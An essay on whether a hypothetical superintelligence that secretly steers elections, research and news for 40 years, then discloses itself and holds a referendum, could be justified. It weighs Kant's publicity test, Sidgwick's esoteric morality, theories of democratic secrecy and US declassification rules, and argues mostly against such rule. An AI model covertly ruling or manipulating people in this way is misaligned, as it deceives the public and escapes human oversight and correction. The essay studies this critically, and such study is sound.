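# Delayed disclosure and later approval of covert rule by a superintelligence

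## A hidden ruler that intends to reveal itself later

Delayed disclosure means concealing a policy while it operates and planning to reveal it later. Governments do this routinely. Police keep a raid secret until it happens, and ministries seal some files for decades before releasing them. The practice is harder to judge when the government itself is concealed. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution, secretly governs people for what it believes is their good. It intends to tell them one day and to answer for what it did.

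Such a ruler can be called a *guardian*. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote against "guardianship", the claim that those who know best should govern. He argued in part that no identifiable group of people had ever shown the competence the job requires. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might appear to have that competence. An objection to the guardian then has to rest on something other than incompetence, which could be that nobody knew about the rule or that nobody agreed to it. A guardian that plans to disclose its rule hopes to repair both problems afterwards, the first by opening its records and the second by asking for approval.

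### Forty years and a referendum

In the example used throughout, a guardian comes into being and nobody notices. For the next 40 years it practises *covert rule*, governing power over people who do not know that anyone is exercising it. It steers elections, research and the news, mostly by small means, such as getting a story to an editor on the right morning, directing a grant to one laboratory instead of its rival, or leaking a candidate's old letters a week before the vote. It also prevents a major war. In year 40 it announces itself, opens its records and holds a referendum on what it has done, and 80% of voters approve.

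The example is generous to the guardian, since the war really was coming, the records are complete and the count is honest. Even so, if the voting age is 18, nobody under 58 has ever voted in an election that the guardian left alone, and nobody under 40 has ever lived outside its rule. Many people who were adults at the start died before the referendum. The 20% who voted no lived under the same rule as everybody else.

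### Where the idea comes from

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book about the future of AI, calls this kind of hidden ruler a "protector god". It is almost all-knowing and all-powerful, and it increases human happiness only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny. It hides well enough that many people doubt it exists, and most of its interventions are too small to notice. Tegmark suggests that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. If the world were drifting into an accidental nuclear war, it could intervene, and people would attribute their escape to luck.

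The protector god lets some preventable suffering happen because preventing all of it would reveal that it exists. Tegmark compares it to the codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know in advance of German submarine attacks but act on only a fraction of them to protect their secret. The protector god also withholds its better technology, and may slow human research to stay far enough ahead to avoid detection. A guardian that opens its records would therefore have to answer for its interventions and also for the people it could have saved but did not, in order to stay hidden.

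In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "benevolent dictator", an AI with similar powers rules openly. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as a society where everybody knows that the AI is in charge and most people view that as a good thing. Tegmark's protector god, which stays hidden, also gives people the sense that their lives are their own work. A hidden ruler that later revealed itself would take that sense away, for the past as well as for the future.

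The same book contains a story closer to steering the news. A group called the Omegas uses an AI named Prometheus to make films, among other things. In a passage in Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018), blockbusters and slick documentaries about nuclear war start coming out together, and commentators notice what seems to be a concerted push to reduce global threats. Tegmark suggests that a protector god could emerge from one version of this story, in which the Omegas hand control to Prometheus and it eventually erases people's knowledge that it exists.

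*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, explores a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers. It would delay the arrival of much more powerful AI, either permanently or until people better understood how to manage it. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry on the proposal, includes among the design features that the nanny yields control to another AI at a predetermined time. But people would build the nanny deliberately and know it was there; Tegmark calls it similar to his protector god "except for the hiding". The guardian in the example combines the hiding of Tegmark's protector god with a predetermined end date like the nanny's.

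Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, would forbid a model from ruling in secret, even if it planned to reveal itself later. It instructs the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even where doing so would prevent a much more dangerous bioweapons attack by someone else. Anthropic accepts that the model won't prevent an attack in this way for the sake of predictability.

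### Kant's publicity test

In political philosophy, publicity is the demand that power, or the principles behind it, be known or knowable to those subject to it. Immanuel Kant turned this demand into a test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the principle on which the agent acts) is incompatible with publicity. The reasoning is that an agent who must keep a principle secret for it to succeed is probably threatening somebody. Kant's example is a large state that plans to absorb a small one lying across its territory. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical, since the agent only asks what would happen if the maxim were public. The test is also purely negative, because a maxim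 that passes may still be unjust for other reasons.

Covert rule fails Kant's publicity test. The guardian's maxim is roughly to steer people's elections, research and news without their knowledge whenever this is for their good. Once the guardian publishes that maxim, people start asking which candidates and headlines are its work, and it can no longer steer them without their knowledge. Kant allowed that a ruler with irresistible force can openly threaten rebels with death, because announcing the threat does not weaken him. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws the uncomfortable consequence that more maxims pass the test when the despot is stronger. A superintelligence might well be strong enough to rule openly, but the guardian has chosen to rule people who believe they are ruling themselves, and no amount of power makes that compatible with an announcement.

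Kant treated it as an axiom that self-defeat is a sign of injustice, but it is fair to ask why. The legal philosopher David Luban has suggested that self-defeat counts against a maxim only if the people who would frustrate it have at least partly justifiable moral grounds for doing so. On this view, if the public resisted a principle merely because it was complicated, that would not show the principle to be unjust, but resistance from people who wanted to choose their own government presumably would.

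### Sidgwick's esoteric morality

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held nearly the opposite view. Utilitarians judge acts by the happiness they produce, and an act that people know about can have quite different results from the same act done secretly. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) therefore thought it conceivably right to do in comparative secrecy "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". One of his examples is lying. An occasional lie may do good while people in general believe that lying is wrong, but the exception has to stay quiet, because the sentiment against lying would decay if everyone came to regard useful lies as legitimate. Sidgwick added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay comparatively secret. This is *esoteric morality*, the view that an act or a doctrine may be right only while it remains secret.

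The guardian is a case of esoteric morality, since it hides both what it does and the principle that is supposed to permit it. It also resembles one of the classes of people for whom Sidgwick thought special exceptions might be valid, those with "exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character".

Sidgwick called these conclusions paradoxical, thought that a conscientious person could rarely be sure enough to act on them, and warned that concealment harms the agent's own habits of truthfulness. But much of this caution is about human weakness, since people misjudge consequences and their bad examples spread. A superintelligence would presumably misjudge less, and Tegmark notes that hiding gets easier as the AI's technology advances. Sidgwick's argument may therefore apply more strongly to the guardian than to a human. These advantages don't reduce the worry about habits of truthfulness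 in the same way, and that worry is serious for a ruler that intends to tell the truth in year 40.

Philosophers still argue about the doctrine. Bernard Williams condemned it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's view that, if consequences determine what is right, it will sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They criticize, among others, Brad Hooker, who requires moral rules to be suitable for public acknowledgement and acceptance. Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Cholbi, in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020), defines the disputed idea more exactly, calling a moral theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on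 it when they decide what to do.

Some of the cases in this debate are much milder than secretly picking the winner of an election. In a 2002 passage that appears in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Peter Singer considers how much moralists should ask people to give to the poor. He says that if a very demanding public standard would lead to worse results than a softer one, moralists ought to advocate the softer one.

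### Why a plan to disclose looks like a middle way

A promise to disclose seems to offer something to both Sidgwick's side and Kant's. Sidgwick defended secrecy only for society as he found it. He wrote that the perplexities of secrecy would vanish in an ideal community of enlightened utilitarians, and that any enlightened utilitarian must want that outcome. A guardian could therefore say that it is keeping quiet only until people are ready. Kant's side would get a day when the public learns what happened and can judge it.

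Governments already delay disclosure in ways that few people mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a state that plans an operation against the local mafia on a given day. If the state announces the date, the mafiosi will hide and the operation will be useless, but that hardly shows the operation is unjust. The need for secrecy ends when the police arrive. Freedom-of-information regimes also delay the release of some documents, through declassification, when they might have refused it outright.

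Planning to reveal itself later might also make the guardian behave better in the meantime. Luban argues that the best way to get officials to form policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will become public. A guardian that expects to open its records in year 40 has some reason in year 12 to avoid doing what it could never defend. The strength of that reason depends on what anyone could do about it in year 40, which may be very little.

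The guardian's secrecy is still much harder to justify than that of the police. People know that the police carry out raids, and they can debate the rules for them beforehand. Public debate and approval of the rules for secrecy, without disclosure of the secrets themselves, is called *second-order publicity*, and the guardian's subjects never had any. A raid is also over quickly, while nearly everyone it affects is still alive to complain.

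### Late disclosure and late approval

Full disclosure and public approval do not have to occur together. The guardian could open every file and still lose the referendum by 80 to 20. It could also announce itself and win the approval of a grateful public while keeping the files shut. Late disclosure raises the question of whether power that people learn about after 40 years meets the demand for publicity or has only stopped violating it. If approval comes late, the question is what the people's verdict can change about acts that are already over.

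*Later approval* is any favourable judgment that the people affected by an act make afterwards, from a formal vote to plain gratitude. People may want it for two different purposes. Approval as *authorisation* makes an act permissible. A homeowner who says "come in" turns what would have been a trespass into a visit, even if the visit goes badly. Approval as *evidence* only suggests that an act was good. Diners' praise does not make a restaurant's food good, and the diners may be wrong about it.

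The lateness of the vote is mainly a problem if the vote is meant to authorise the guardian's rule rather than serve as evidence about it. Giving a burglar permission to enter a week after he has left does not obviously change anything about the burglary. The referendum could more plausibly authorise the guardian to carry on from year 41, because that would be ordinary consent in advance, but it does not follow that it authorised years 1 to 40. Authorisation would also mean that the 80% had somehow waived a complaint that belonged partly to the other 20%. If the vote is treated as evidence, the 20% are witnesses on the other side, and their reasons may matter more than their number.

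Waiting often improves the evidence. In year 40 people can look at the peace and read the files on the war, which nobody could have done in year 1. But they will also have spent 40 years reading news that the guardian steered. Their verdict is therefore open to challenge under Williams's *critical theory principle*, which holds that accepting a justification does not count if the power being justified produced the acceptance.

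Even excellent evidence that a hidden ruler had governed well would not establish its right to rule. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who called the step from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Philip Pettit's theory of freedom goes further. It holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used, so a spotless record is no defence. Theories that treat the state as a trustee don't require the beneficiaries to have chosen their trustee, but they do require that the beneficiaries be able to dismiss it, which people cannot do if they don't know the ruler exists.

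Joseph Raz's account is probably the most promising way to argue from evidence to authority. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have, and people can assess that from a track record without understanding how the authority thinks. But on Rost's reading, Raz limited this to cases where the subjects can evaluate the authority's performance independently. For 40 years, the guardian's subjects could not do this because they did not know they were being ruled. After the disclosure, they can try to evaluate its performance using records that the guardian kept.

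## Which demands of publicity a later disclosure can meet

People want power to be public so that they can take part in decisions, plan their lives, deter abuse, find mistakes while somebody can still fix them, and hold their rulers to account. A disclosure in year 40 serves some of these purposes much better than others, so delayed disclosure should be judged on each of them.

### What can wait until year 40

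Abazi (2015), in *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union*, a legal study of classified information, argues that disclosure after a decision can be enough for accountability but not for public deliberation. Citizens deliberate to influence the decision, so they need the information before it is made.

Accountability and deliberation also need different kinds of information. An overseer checking for abuse needs to know in detail who did what, when and how. Citizens can deliberate with much less detail, as long as they know which interests are at stake and what means the government proposes to use. In Abazi's example, people debating surveillance have to know what powers the intelligence agencies hold and roughly how far they use them, but they don't need the agencies' files.

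The guardian does almost exactly the opposite. It withholds the few general facts that a debate would require until year 40, when it releases a vast amount of detail. People in year 5 could have argued about whether an AI may leak a candidate's letters to prevent a war if they had known that an AI was doing such things. They wouldn't have needed the letters or the candidate's name. A debate in year 41 can still settle what happens next, but it can't affect any election in the previous 40 years.

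Planning has a similar problem. Legal philosophers of different schools hold that laws must be public to guide what people do. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, quotes Joseph Raz's version, that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them". But some laws instruct only officials, and Lon Fuller observed that most modern laws concern particular trades, so it hardly matters that the average citizen has never heard of them. The guardian might therefore argue that it gave citizens no orders, and that nobody suffered for breaking a rule they could not have known.

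But people plan around their past successes and failures as well as around orders. Suppose the guardian steers a grant away from a scientist's laboratory in year 8. She concludes that her idea was weak and leaves the field. The guardian also causes a candidate to lose an election, and he drops his policies because he thinks voters disliked them. In year 40 both learn that they were wrong about why they failed and that they based the rest of their careers on that mistake. The disclosure has some value because it corrects the belief, but they can't go back and choose again.

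Errors last longer when nobody outside can see them. A mistake that the guardian makes in year 3 stands for 37 years unless the guardian notices it. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the period, the average wait for public scrutiny is 20 years. A superintelligence would presumably catch many of its own mistakes, but some will be about what people want or what a policy is like to live under. People usually supply that information by complaining to whoever is responsible, but under covert rule they complain to the wrong people. Mokrosinska concedes that even ordinary retrospective disclosure lets citizens investigate a policy and blame those who made it but gives them little chance to put things right. She therefore looks to earlier disclosure to small groups, such as parliamentary or judicial committees, whereas the guardian in the example told nobody.

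Deterrence can work while the rule is still secret, because it depends on what the ruler expects, not on what the public knows. Luban's argument about officials who expect exposure relies on this. Mokrosinska reports a related argument by the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser that members of oversight committees have some incentive to act responsibly if their proceedings may later reach a wider audience. But people outside can't add to the pressure by threatening to punish a guardian they have never heard of.

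Of the purposes publicity serves, holding rulers to account is the one a late disclosure can serve best, but Abazi sets two conditions. Citizens must know that a secret exists, and overseers must be able to obtain information without relying on the secret-keeper's discretion. She also warns that a secret-keeper who releases information incompletely or late can make a policy look successful when nobody can review it. The guardian fails the first condition for 40 years. If the only records are its own, it fails the second even after the disclosure.

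Abazi is not entirely consistent about timing. Her summary allows accountability to begin after the fact, yet she also writes that oversight aims to prevent abuse and that overseers need full and timely access. These positions fit together if "after the fact" means fairly soon. A committee that examines a police raid a month later can discipline the officer in charge and compensate the family whose door he broke down. After 40 years the family may be dead, and telling their grandchildren what happened is a poor substitute.

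### Secrets that people know about

Democracies can also make secrecy tolerable by telling people about it in advance. The best-known account is the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). As Mokrosinska presents his argument, citizens cannot authorise policies they know nothing about, and they cannot hold officials to account without knowing what the officials are doing and why.

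Thompson's answer is second-order publicity, in which officials admit that they are keeping secrets, explain why in terms of general policy, and disclose how they adopt and carry out secret policies. Citizens who know the government's anti-terrorism policy and its rules for classifying intelligence can object to either, even though they will never read the intelligence. They can therefore consent to a secret programme or refuse to.

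Thompson admitted elsewhere that people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular application of it. A voter may approve of "covert measures against terrorism" and be appalled by one of the measures. Later disclosure helps with this problem when the public has approved the rules first. On reading the files 30 years later, the public can compare the programme it imagined with the one it got, and change the rules. The guardian offers the files without the earlier approval, so the public has no approved rules to compare them with.

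The absence of advance notice also affects what kind of secret covert rule is. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) applies to governments a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private dealings. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance but doesn't know what anyone said, the secret is shallow. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is deep. She can ask about a meeting she has heard of, or decide not to bother, but no amount of vigilance protects her against a perfectly deep secret. Scheppele concluded that such secrets are presumptively unjust.

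Pozen points out that Scheppele's account makes no room for benevolent deep secrets, such as a surprise party whose host doesn't want the guest of honour to suspect anything. The guardian can't defend its secrecy by comparing it to such a party. Someone who dislikes surprises can tell her friends so, and they will know whom she means and what she is asking, but people who don't know that the guardian arranges elections can't tell it to stop.

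In Pozen's view, a secret's depth is a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. Delayed disclosure improves the guardian's position only on the last of these, and disclosure after 40 years is a modest improvement. Until then, no human knows anything about the secret.

Secrets that governments later declassify are often much shallower. Pozen reports that US executive agencies counted 23,421,098 classification activities in fiscal year 2008. An American who reads that figure knows that the secrets exist, that there are a great many of them, and which branch of government is keeping them, though not what any of the documents contain. That is enough to request a document or to vote for a candidate who promises to classify less.

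Some secrets that were later declassified were much deeper at first. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, was hidden from the American public and often from the people working on it. In an intermediate case, described in the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the Polish government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had secret prisons on its territory. Such a refusal leaves citizens unsure whether the government has anything to hide, but they know what question it won't answer and can keep asking it.

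### Authority without knowing the details

Mokrosinska doubts that citizens' ignorance of a policy's details undermines its authority. On her account, democratic decisions bind people because the right body made them in the right way, within certain limits, and not because of what they contain. Philosophers call this content-independent authority. Citizens authorise the procedure and don't have to study every policy it produces. Mokrosinska argues that if they can authorise policies they have never read, they can also authorise policies the state hides from them, because they need to know only where the policies came from.

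A secret programme with a proper democratic origin has authority from the day the state adopts it, so later disclosure isn't needed to establish that authority. Publishing the file decades later serves accountability.

This leaves the guardian worse off than Thompson's account does. Its subjects' ignorance of the details would no longer count against it, but its policies have no democratic origin. People had no procedure to authorise in year 12, and opening the records in year 40 cannot create one retroactively.

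Mokrosinska also limits the state's right to secrecy to shallow secrets, which are those citizens know are being kept. When a government marks a file as classified, it tells citizens to keep out, and they can obey. If the government hides the restriction itself, the restriction cannot guide anyone, so it has no authority on Raz's view. Citizens also cannot demand an account of a programme they have never thought of. The guardian's secrecy fails on both grounds.

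Mokrosinska applies this even to the Manhattan Project, which the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defended as a matter of democratic self-preservation. She compares it to breaking into somebody's car to drive an accident victim to hospital. The good purpose may justify the break-in, but it doesn't change what sort of act it was. Similarly, preventing a war might conceivably justify deep secrecy without making it an exercise of democratic authority. The guardian's defenders could accept that and say that preventing the war matters more, but they would then be giving up the claim that disclosure makes the rule democratic.

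### Could the guardian announce its policy in general terms?

Kant's publicity test applies to the maxim and not to the individual act, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, may leave room for actual secrecy. A police force can announce that it raids suspects' homes without warning and that a court reviews the raids afterwards, and its raids will work about as well as before. A ministry can likewise publish a policy of refusing to confirm whether certain documents exist. The guardian might therefore try to pass the test with the maxim "rule secretly now, disclose later".

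Suppose the guardian had announced in year 0 that it would steer elections, research and the news for the next 40 years, that nobody would know which events were its work, and that it would open all the records at the end. It could probably still have steered them, because the announcement would not have revealed which editor got which story. To that extent, the comparison with the police is fair.

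But people would then know they had a ruler. They could debate the arrangement and vote on it, limit it to preventing wars, or try to shut it down. The details would be a shallow secret, and with public approval of the rules the arrangement might even be defensible, but it would no longer be covert rule. The guardian in the example denied people a choice about the arrangement, so it cannot defend its conduct by pointing to an announcement that would have given them one.

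The two announcements also leave out very different amounts. Abazi notes that police planning an arrest hide only the time, place and names, and usually only until the arrest. The guardian has to hide its own existence for 40 years.

An obvious objection to testing maxims in this way is that one act fits many descriptions, so the agent can get any result it wants by choosing the description. The guardian could choose a vaguer maxim, such as "act for people's good, and tell them about it when it is safe". This passes because hardly anyone who heard it would resist, but the head of a secret police force could adopt it too. A maxim can also be too specific, since even a proper raid fails the test if the maxim includes the house and the hour.

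The test therefore needs a rule about how general a maxim may be. A sensible rule is that the announcement must include the features to which the affected people would reasonably object. Luban's qualification to Kant, that resistance counts only if its moral grounds are at least partly justifiable, suggests which objections matter. In a raid, the objectionable features are surprise and force, and the police can announce both. In covert rule, they are the hidden ruler and the interference with elections, which a maxim about "people's good" leaves out. Such a maxim also falls short of what Abazi requires for deliberation, because it states an interest but not the means.

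Announced rules also differ in whether an outsider could catch the ruler breaking them. If the police promise that a court will review every raid, a journalist can find a raid that no court reviewed. But if the guardian promises to "act for people's good" and is also the judge of what is good, it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach.

In practice, even a rule that sounds narrow can be applied too generally. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets the executive veto a disclosure in "exceptional circumstances", and the government used this power to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Blog of the APA quotes the Information Commissioner's objection that if ministers vetoed most orders to release Cabinet minutes, such minutes would count as exceptional by definition. The public could then hardly expect to see the most important ones in less than 30 years.

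In the same essay, Mokrosinska finds this weakness in appeals to necessity generally. Officials set a threshold of danger above which they may break the ordinary rules, then lower it when an unforeseen threat arises. Since they can lower it again for the next threat, necessity sets no real limit, and she concludes that it cannot give a state the authority to act in secret. A rule to "disclose when it is safe" could be stretched in the same way. A fixed date is better because people can see when it has passed, provided they know the date beforehand.

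### A defence of laws that work only in secret

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh rejects the idea that a good law must be able to survive being made public. *Logically Private Laws* (MacIntosh 2018) describes laws whose existence, legitimacy, goodness and effectiveness all depend on their not being widely known. If such a law became widely known, wrongdoers would evade it, and the people it benefits would mistakenly vote it away. Secret surveillance laws are the obvious example, but he also gives gentler ones. A president might take money meant for a war and secretly spend it on education and psychotherapy for the country's enemies, knowing that voters would prefer revenge.

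MacIntosh would permit these laws in either of two situations. In the first, "universal justice", one set of arrangements offers everybody better prospects than any other, but some people are too ignorant or weak-willed to cooperate and would ruin it for everyone, themselves included. The state may then secretly manipulate these people's circumstances, or even imprison or kill them, provided the arrangements still gave them a better chance of a good life than any alternative that was also best for everyone else. In the second, "absolute war", no arrangement is best for all, and each side's best arrangement puts it at war with the other. Each side may then make secret laws in self-defence.

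The guardian would have to rely on universal justice, because pleading absolute war would mean admitting that it ruled for one side. To do so, it must show that its arrangement was better for everybody than any alternative, including one in which it announced itself in year 1 and offered to help openly in preventing the war. The fact that it prevented the war shows only that its rule was better than the war.

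MacIntosh also has an answer to the worry about fair warning. A law may work by authorising officials to step in, rather than by getting people to obey it. He borrows an example from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who separated rules for the public from rules for judges. The public rule is "don't steal", but judges also have a rule to be lenient with people who stole out of need. Keeping the judges' rule quiet preserves the deterrent. In this example, people can plan around the public rule well enough, and the secret does them no harm if they come to trial. The scientist who lost her grant had no such protection, because the public rule that grants go to the best proposals was false in her case.

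MacIntosh uses the story of Ulysses to explain how a secret law can express the will of people who would repeal it. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him when he begs for release. A public that wants security, and expects its resolve to weaken, might want its government to act in ways that the public will later try to stop. MacIntosh concedes that Americans gave no explicit order of this kind after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He finds an implicit one in their acceptance of the Constitution, which on his reading arguably lets presidents do what they think necessary to defend the country. He is unsure how broad such an authorisation can be, and whether people must have foreseen that it might include secret laws.

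The guardian's case is much weaker than the president's, because its subjects had no constitution that mentioned it. They also never gave an order as Ulysses did, knowing which ropes and sailors he was dealing with.

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, objects that a state that hides even the existence of its secrets accepts no limits on its power. MacIntosh replies that elected overseers, judges and the president's successors still limit what a president can do. He answers the complaint that this scrutiny comes too late by saying that the same is true of any part of government that must act in haste, and that the Constitution arguably allows a president to use force first and answer for it later. These replies are reasonable for a president in an emergency, but they give little support to a ruler with no overseers and no successor, and haste would be an odd defence of a programme that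 lasted 40 years.

MacIntosh comes closest to the case of the guardian when he imagines an angel that, for all anyone knows, is ready to nudge social arrangements towards the general welfare. He suggests that most people would be happy for this to happen and would be prepared to pray for it. He concludes that if judges, journalists or business leaders are secretly doing the same thing, they are expressing people's will even though people don't know about it.

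The example is persuasive partly because the reader already knows that the angel is an angel. Someone living under a hidden ruler can't tell whether the prayer has brought an angel or a being with less benevolent plans. Being glad that something happened is also different from having authorised it, just as a person can like a present without having agreed to pay for it. MacIntosh admits that critics could reasonably demand some guarantee of good results. He proposes that citizens vote for education that teaches future officials to value the public interest, but the guardian's subjects had no say in how it came to hold its values.

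Even on MacIntosh's view, the justification for a secret law can expire. He writes that such laws have a "half-life" and that leaders have a duty to review them periodically. Once a threat has passed, or turns out to have been smaller than it seemed, the reason for secrecy ends. This creates a difficulty for a plan that fixes disclosure in year 40. If the guardian removed the danger of war in year 15, it needs a separate justification for staying hidden for the next 25 years.

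The review must also distinguish a public whose resolve is failing from one that has changed its mind for good reasons, a distinction MacIntosh insists on. An elected government can at least hear the arguments and lose an election over them, but the guardian must decide which has happened without asking anybody, and it also influences the elections.

### What two AI developers tell their models

Two AI companies have published rules for their own models that bear on covert influence. One of them, Anthropic, tells Claude in its 2026 constitution that if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Like Kant's test, this rule concerns willingness to disclose and sets no date for disclosure. A guardian that looked forward to disclosing its rule in year 40 could therefore claim to pass.

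In its guidance on illegitimate power, Anthropic asks whether power is open or relies on concealment, whether it is subject to meaningful checks, and whether people can later contest or undo it. A disclosure in year 40 might let people contest the guardian's power from then on, but its earlier rule would still have been concealed and without meaningful checks. Anthropic accepts some shallow secrets. For example, a business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

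The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the assistant from ever trying to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. A plan to disclose the facts later would not have excused concealing them. The guardian never asked people what their agenda was, which weakens any claim that by pursuing their good it was pursuing their agenda and not its own.

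## Declassification and sunset rules: how they work and how often they hold

The guardian's defence depends heavily on a promised date, and governments have made enough such promises to show what tends to happen when the date arrives. The United States has unusually detailed rules for two kinds of deadline: declassification, which ends the secrecy of a record, and *sunset rules*, which end a power on a set date unless somebody renews it.

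### How an American secret becomes public

A U.S. government secret usually starts with an official who holds original classification authority, the power to decide for the first time that information needs protection. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists 1,661 delegations of this authority across 19 agencies, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. The official must reasonably expect that disclosure would damage national security, and for a Top Secret marking the expected damage must be "exceptionally grave".

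Far more people classify information by copying it from material that is already classified. An analyst who quotes a Secret cable in a memo has to mark the memo Secret too, and needs no special authority to do it. This derivative classification made up about 99% of the 23 million classification activities that Pozen reported for 2008. Derivative classifiers work from guides that list what to protect and for how long. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found eight deficient in some respect, including one that did not properly specify dates or events for declassification.

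The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed on December 29, 2009. The Oversight Office still named it as the governing order in August 2025, and its appeals panel was handling cases in September 2026. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, so a later president can rewrite it without asking Congress. Under Bill Clinton's 1995 order, old records were to start becoming public automatically in April 2000. Clinton and then George W. Bush used this power to postpone the date, and automatic declassification took effect at the end of 2006.

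Officials who classify something have to give a date or event for its release. If they can't settle on an earlier one, the period is normally 10 years, though they can set it at up to 25 years for more sensitive information. Separately, records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, whether or not anybody has reviewed them. Under this rule, a cable written on March 3, 2001 would be declassified on December 31, 2026.

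Each record has its own clock. Under the American rule, the guardian's files from year 1 would come due in year 26, and by the end of year 40 the public would have the files from the first 15 years. The guardian's single date keeps the oldest files closed for almost the whole 40 years. (A file from year 1 would also give away everything that came after it, so a ruler that wants to stay hidden can't use a rolling schedule.)

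Agencies can exempt specific information from the 25-year rule if its release would clearly do one of nine kinds of harm, such as exposing a human source, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or seriously damaging relations with another government. Most exempt records are then due for declassification at 50 years. Information that would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay closed longer, and in extraordinary cases agencies can ask to withhold other information. Agencies need the appeals panel's approval to keep anything closed beyond 75 years. The order bans indefinite classification, but it sets no date after which agencies can no longer request extensions. The 25-year rule does not cover nuclear weapons data, which are governed by a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

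The agency that created a record normally reviews it. But many records contain information from several agencies, and each wants to check its own part, so a record can stay closed for years after its automatic declassification deadline. When Obama signed the order, he described a backlog of more than 400 million pages at the National Archives. These pages had passed the deadline, but the public still couldn't read them because agencies had not finished consulting one another or had doubts about earlier reviews. He set up a National Declassification Center to clear the backlog and gave it until the end of 2013.

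In fiscal year 2015, agencies reviewed about 87 million pages of historically valuable records and declassified about 37 million, or 42%. The percentage is a crude measure because it counts a page of old supply orders the same as a page about a coup. In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees whose main duty was declassification, including 539 on freedom-of-information requests and 390 on automatic declassification. The Oversight Office told the president that much of the government's information is still on paper, and listed overclassification among the system's longstanding problems.

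People outside government can also start a review by identifying a classified document and asking the agency to look at it again. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel has released at least some additional material from more than half of the documents it has decided on, so agencies evidently withhold a good deal that other officials think is safe to release. But its members all come from the executive branch, including the State, Defense and Justice departments, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* notes that Congress makes the final decision under some declassification procedures, the president under others, and the originating agency under still others.

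### Records about September 11

Shortly before it dissolved in 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 wrote to the Archivist of the United States asking for its records to be released to the greatest extent possible. But neither the commission nor the Archivist had the legal power to declassify them, as the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) explains. The Board itself can only recommend a release. The president chooses five of its nine members, and congressional leaders choose the other four.

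On May 28, 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) named two sets of records that the Board wanted opened first. One was a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief had contained about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The other was 17 transcripts of interviews with the president, the vice president, senior officials and experts. The government had released the interview with George W. Bush and Dick Cheney in 2022, with redactions. The Board wrote that keeping such records classified for more than two decades, against the 9/11 Commission's stated wishes, raised serious concerns about accountability and public trust.

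The position changed within four months. On June 30 the Board wrote to President Trump, calling the coming 25th anniversary a unique opportunity. The National Security Council then directed the appeals panel to review the records, but five important interviews were still pending on September 1. On September 11 the government released the summary and those interviews, including those with the former CIA director George Tenet and the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) attributes the release to nearly two decades of advocacy and adds that other records still need review. The CIA released 71 items from the daily briefs the same day, with more than 100 pages of previously unseen analysis.

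The commission's interviews date mostly from 2003 and 2004, so under the usual 25-year rule they would have been due for automatic declassification at the end of 2028 or 2029. Any daily brief from late 1998 would have been due at the end of 2023, unless the CIA had exempted it. The records came out earlier because people who knew what was missing kept asking for it by name, and because an anniversary made refusing awkward. Nobody could have campaigned for the guardian's files in this way.

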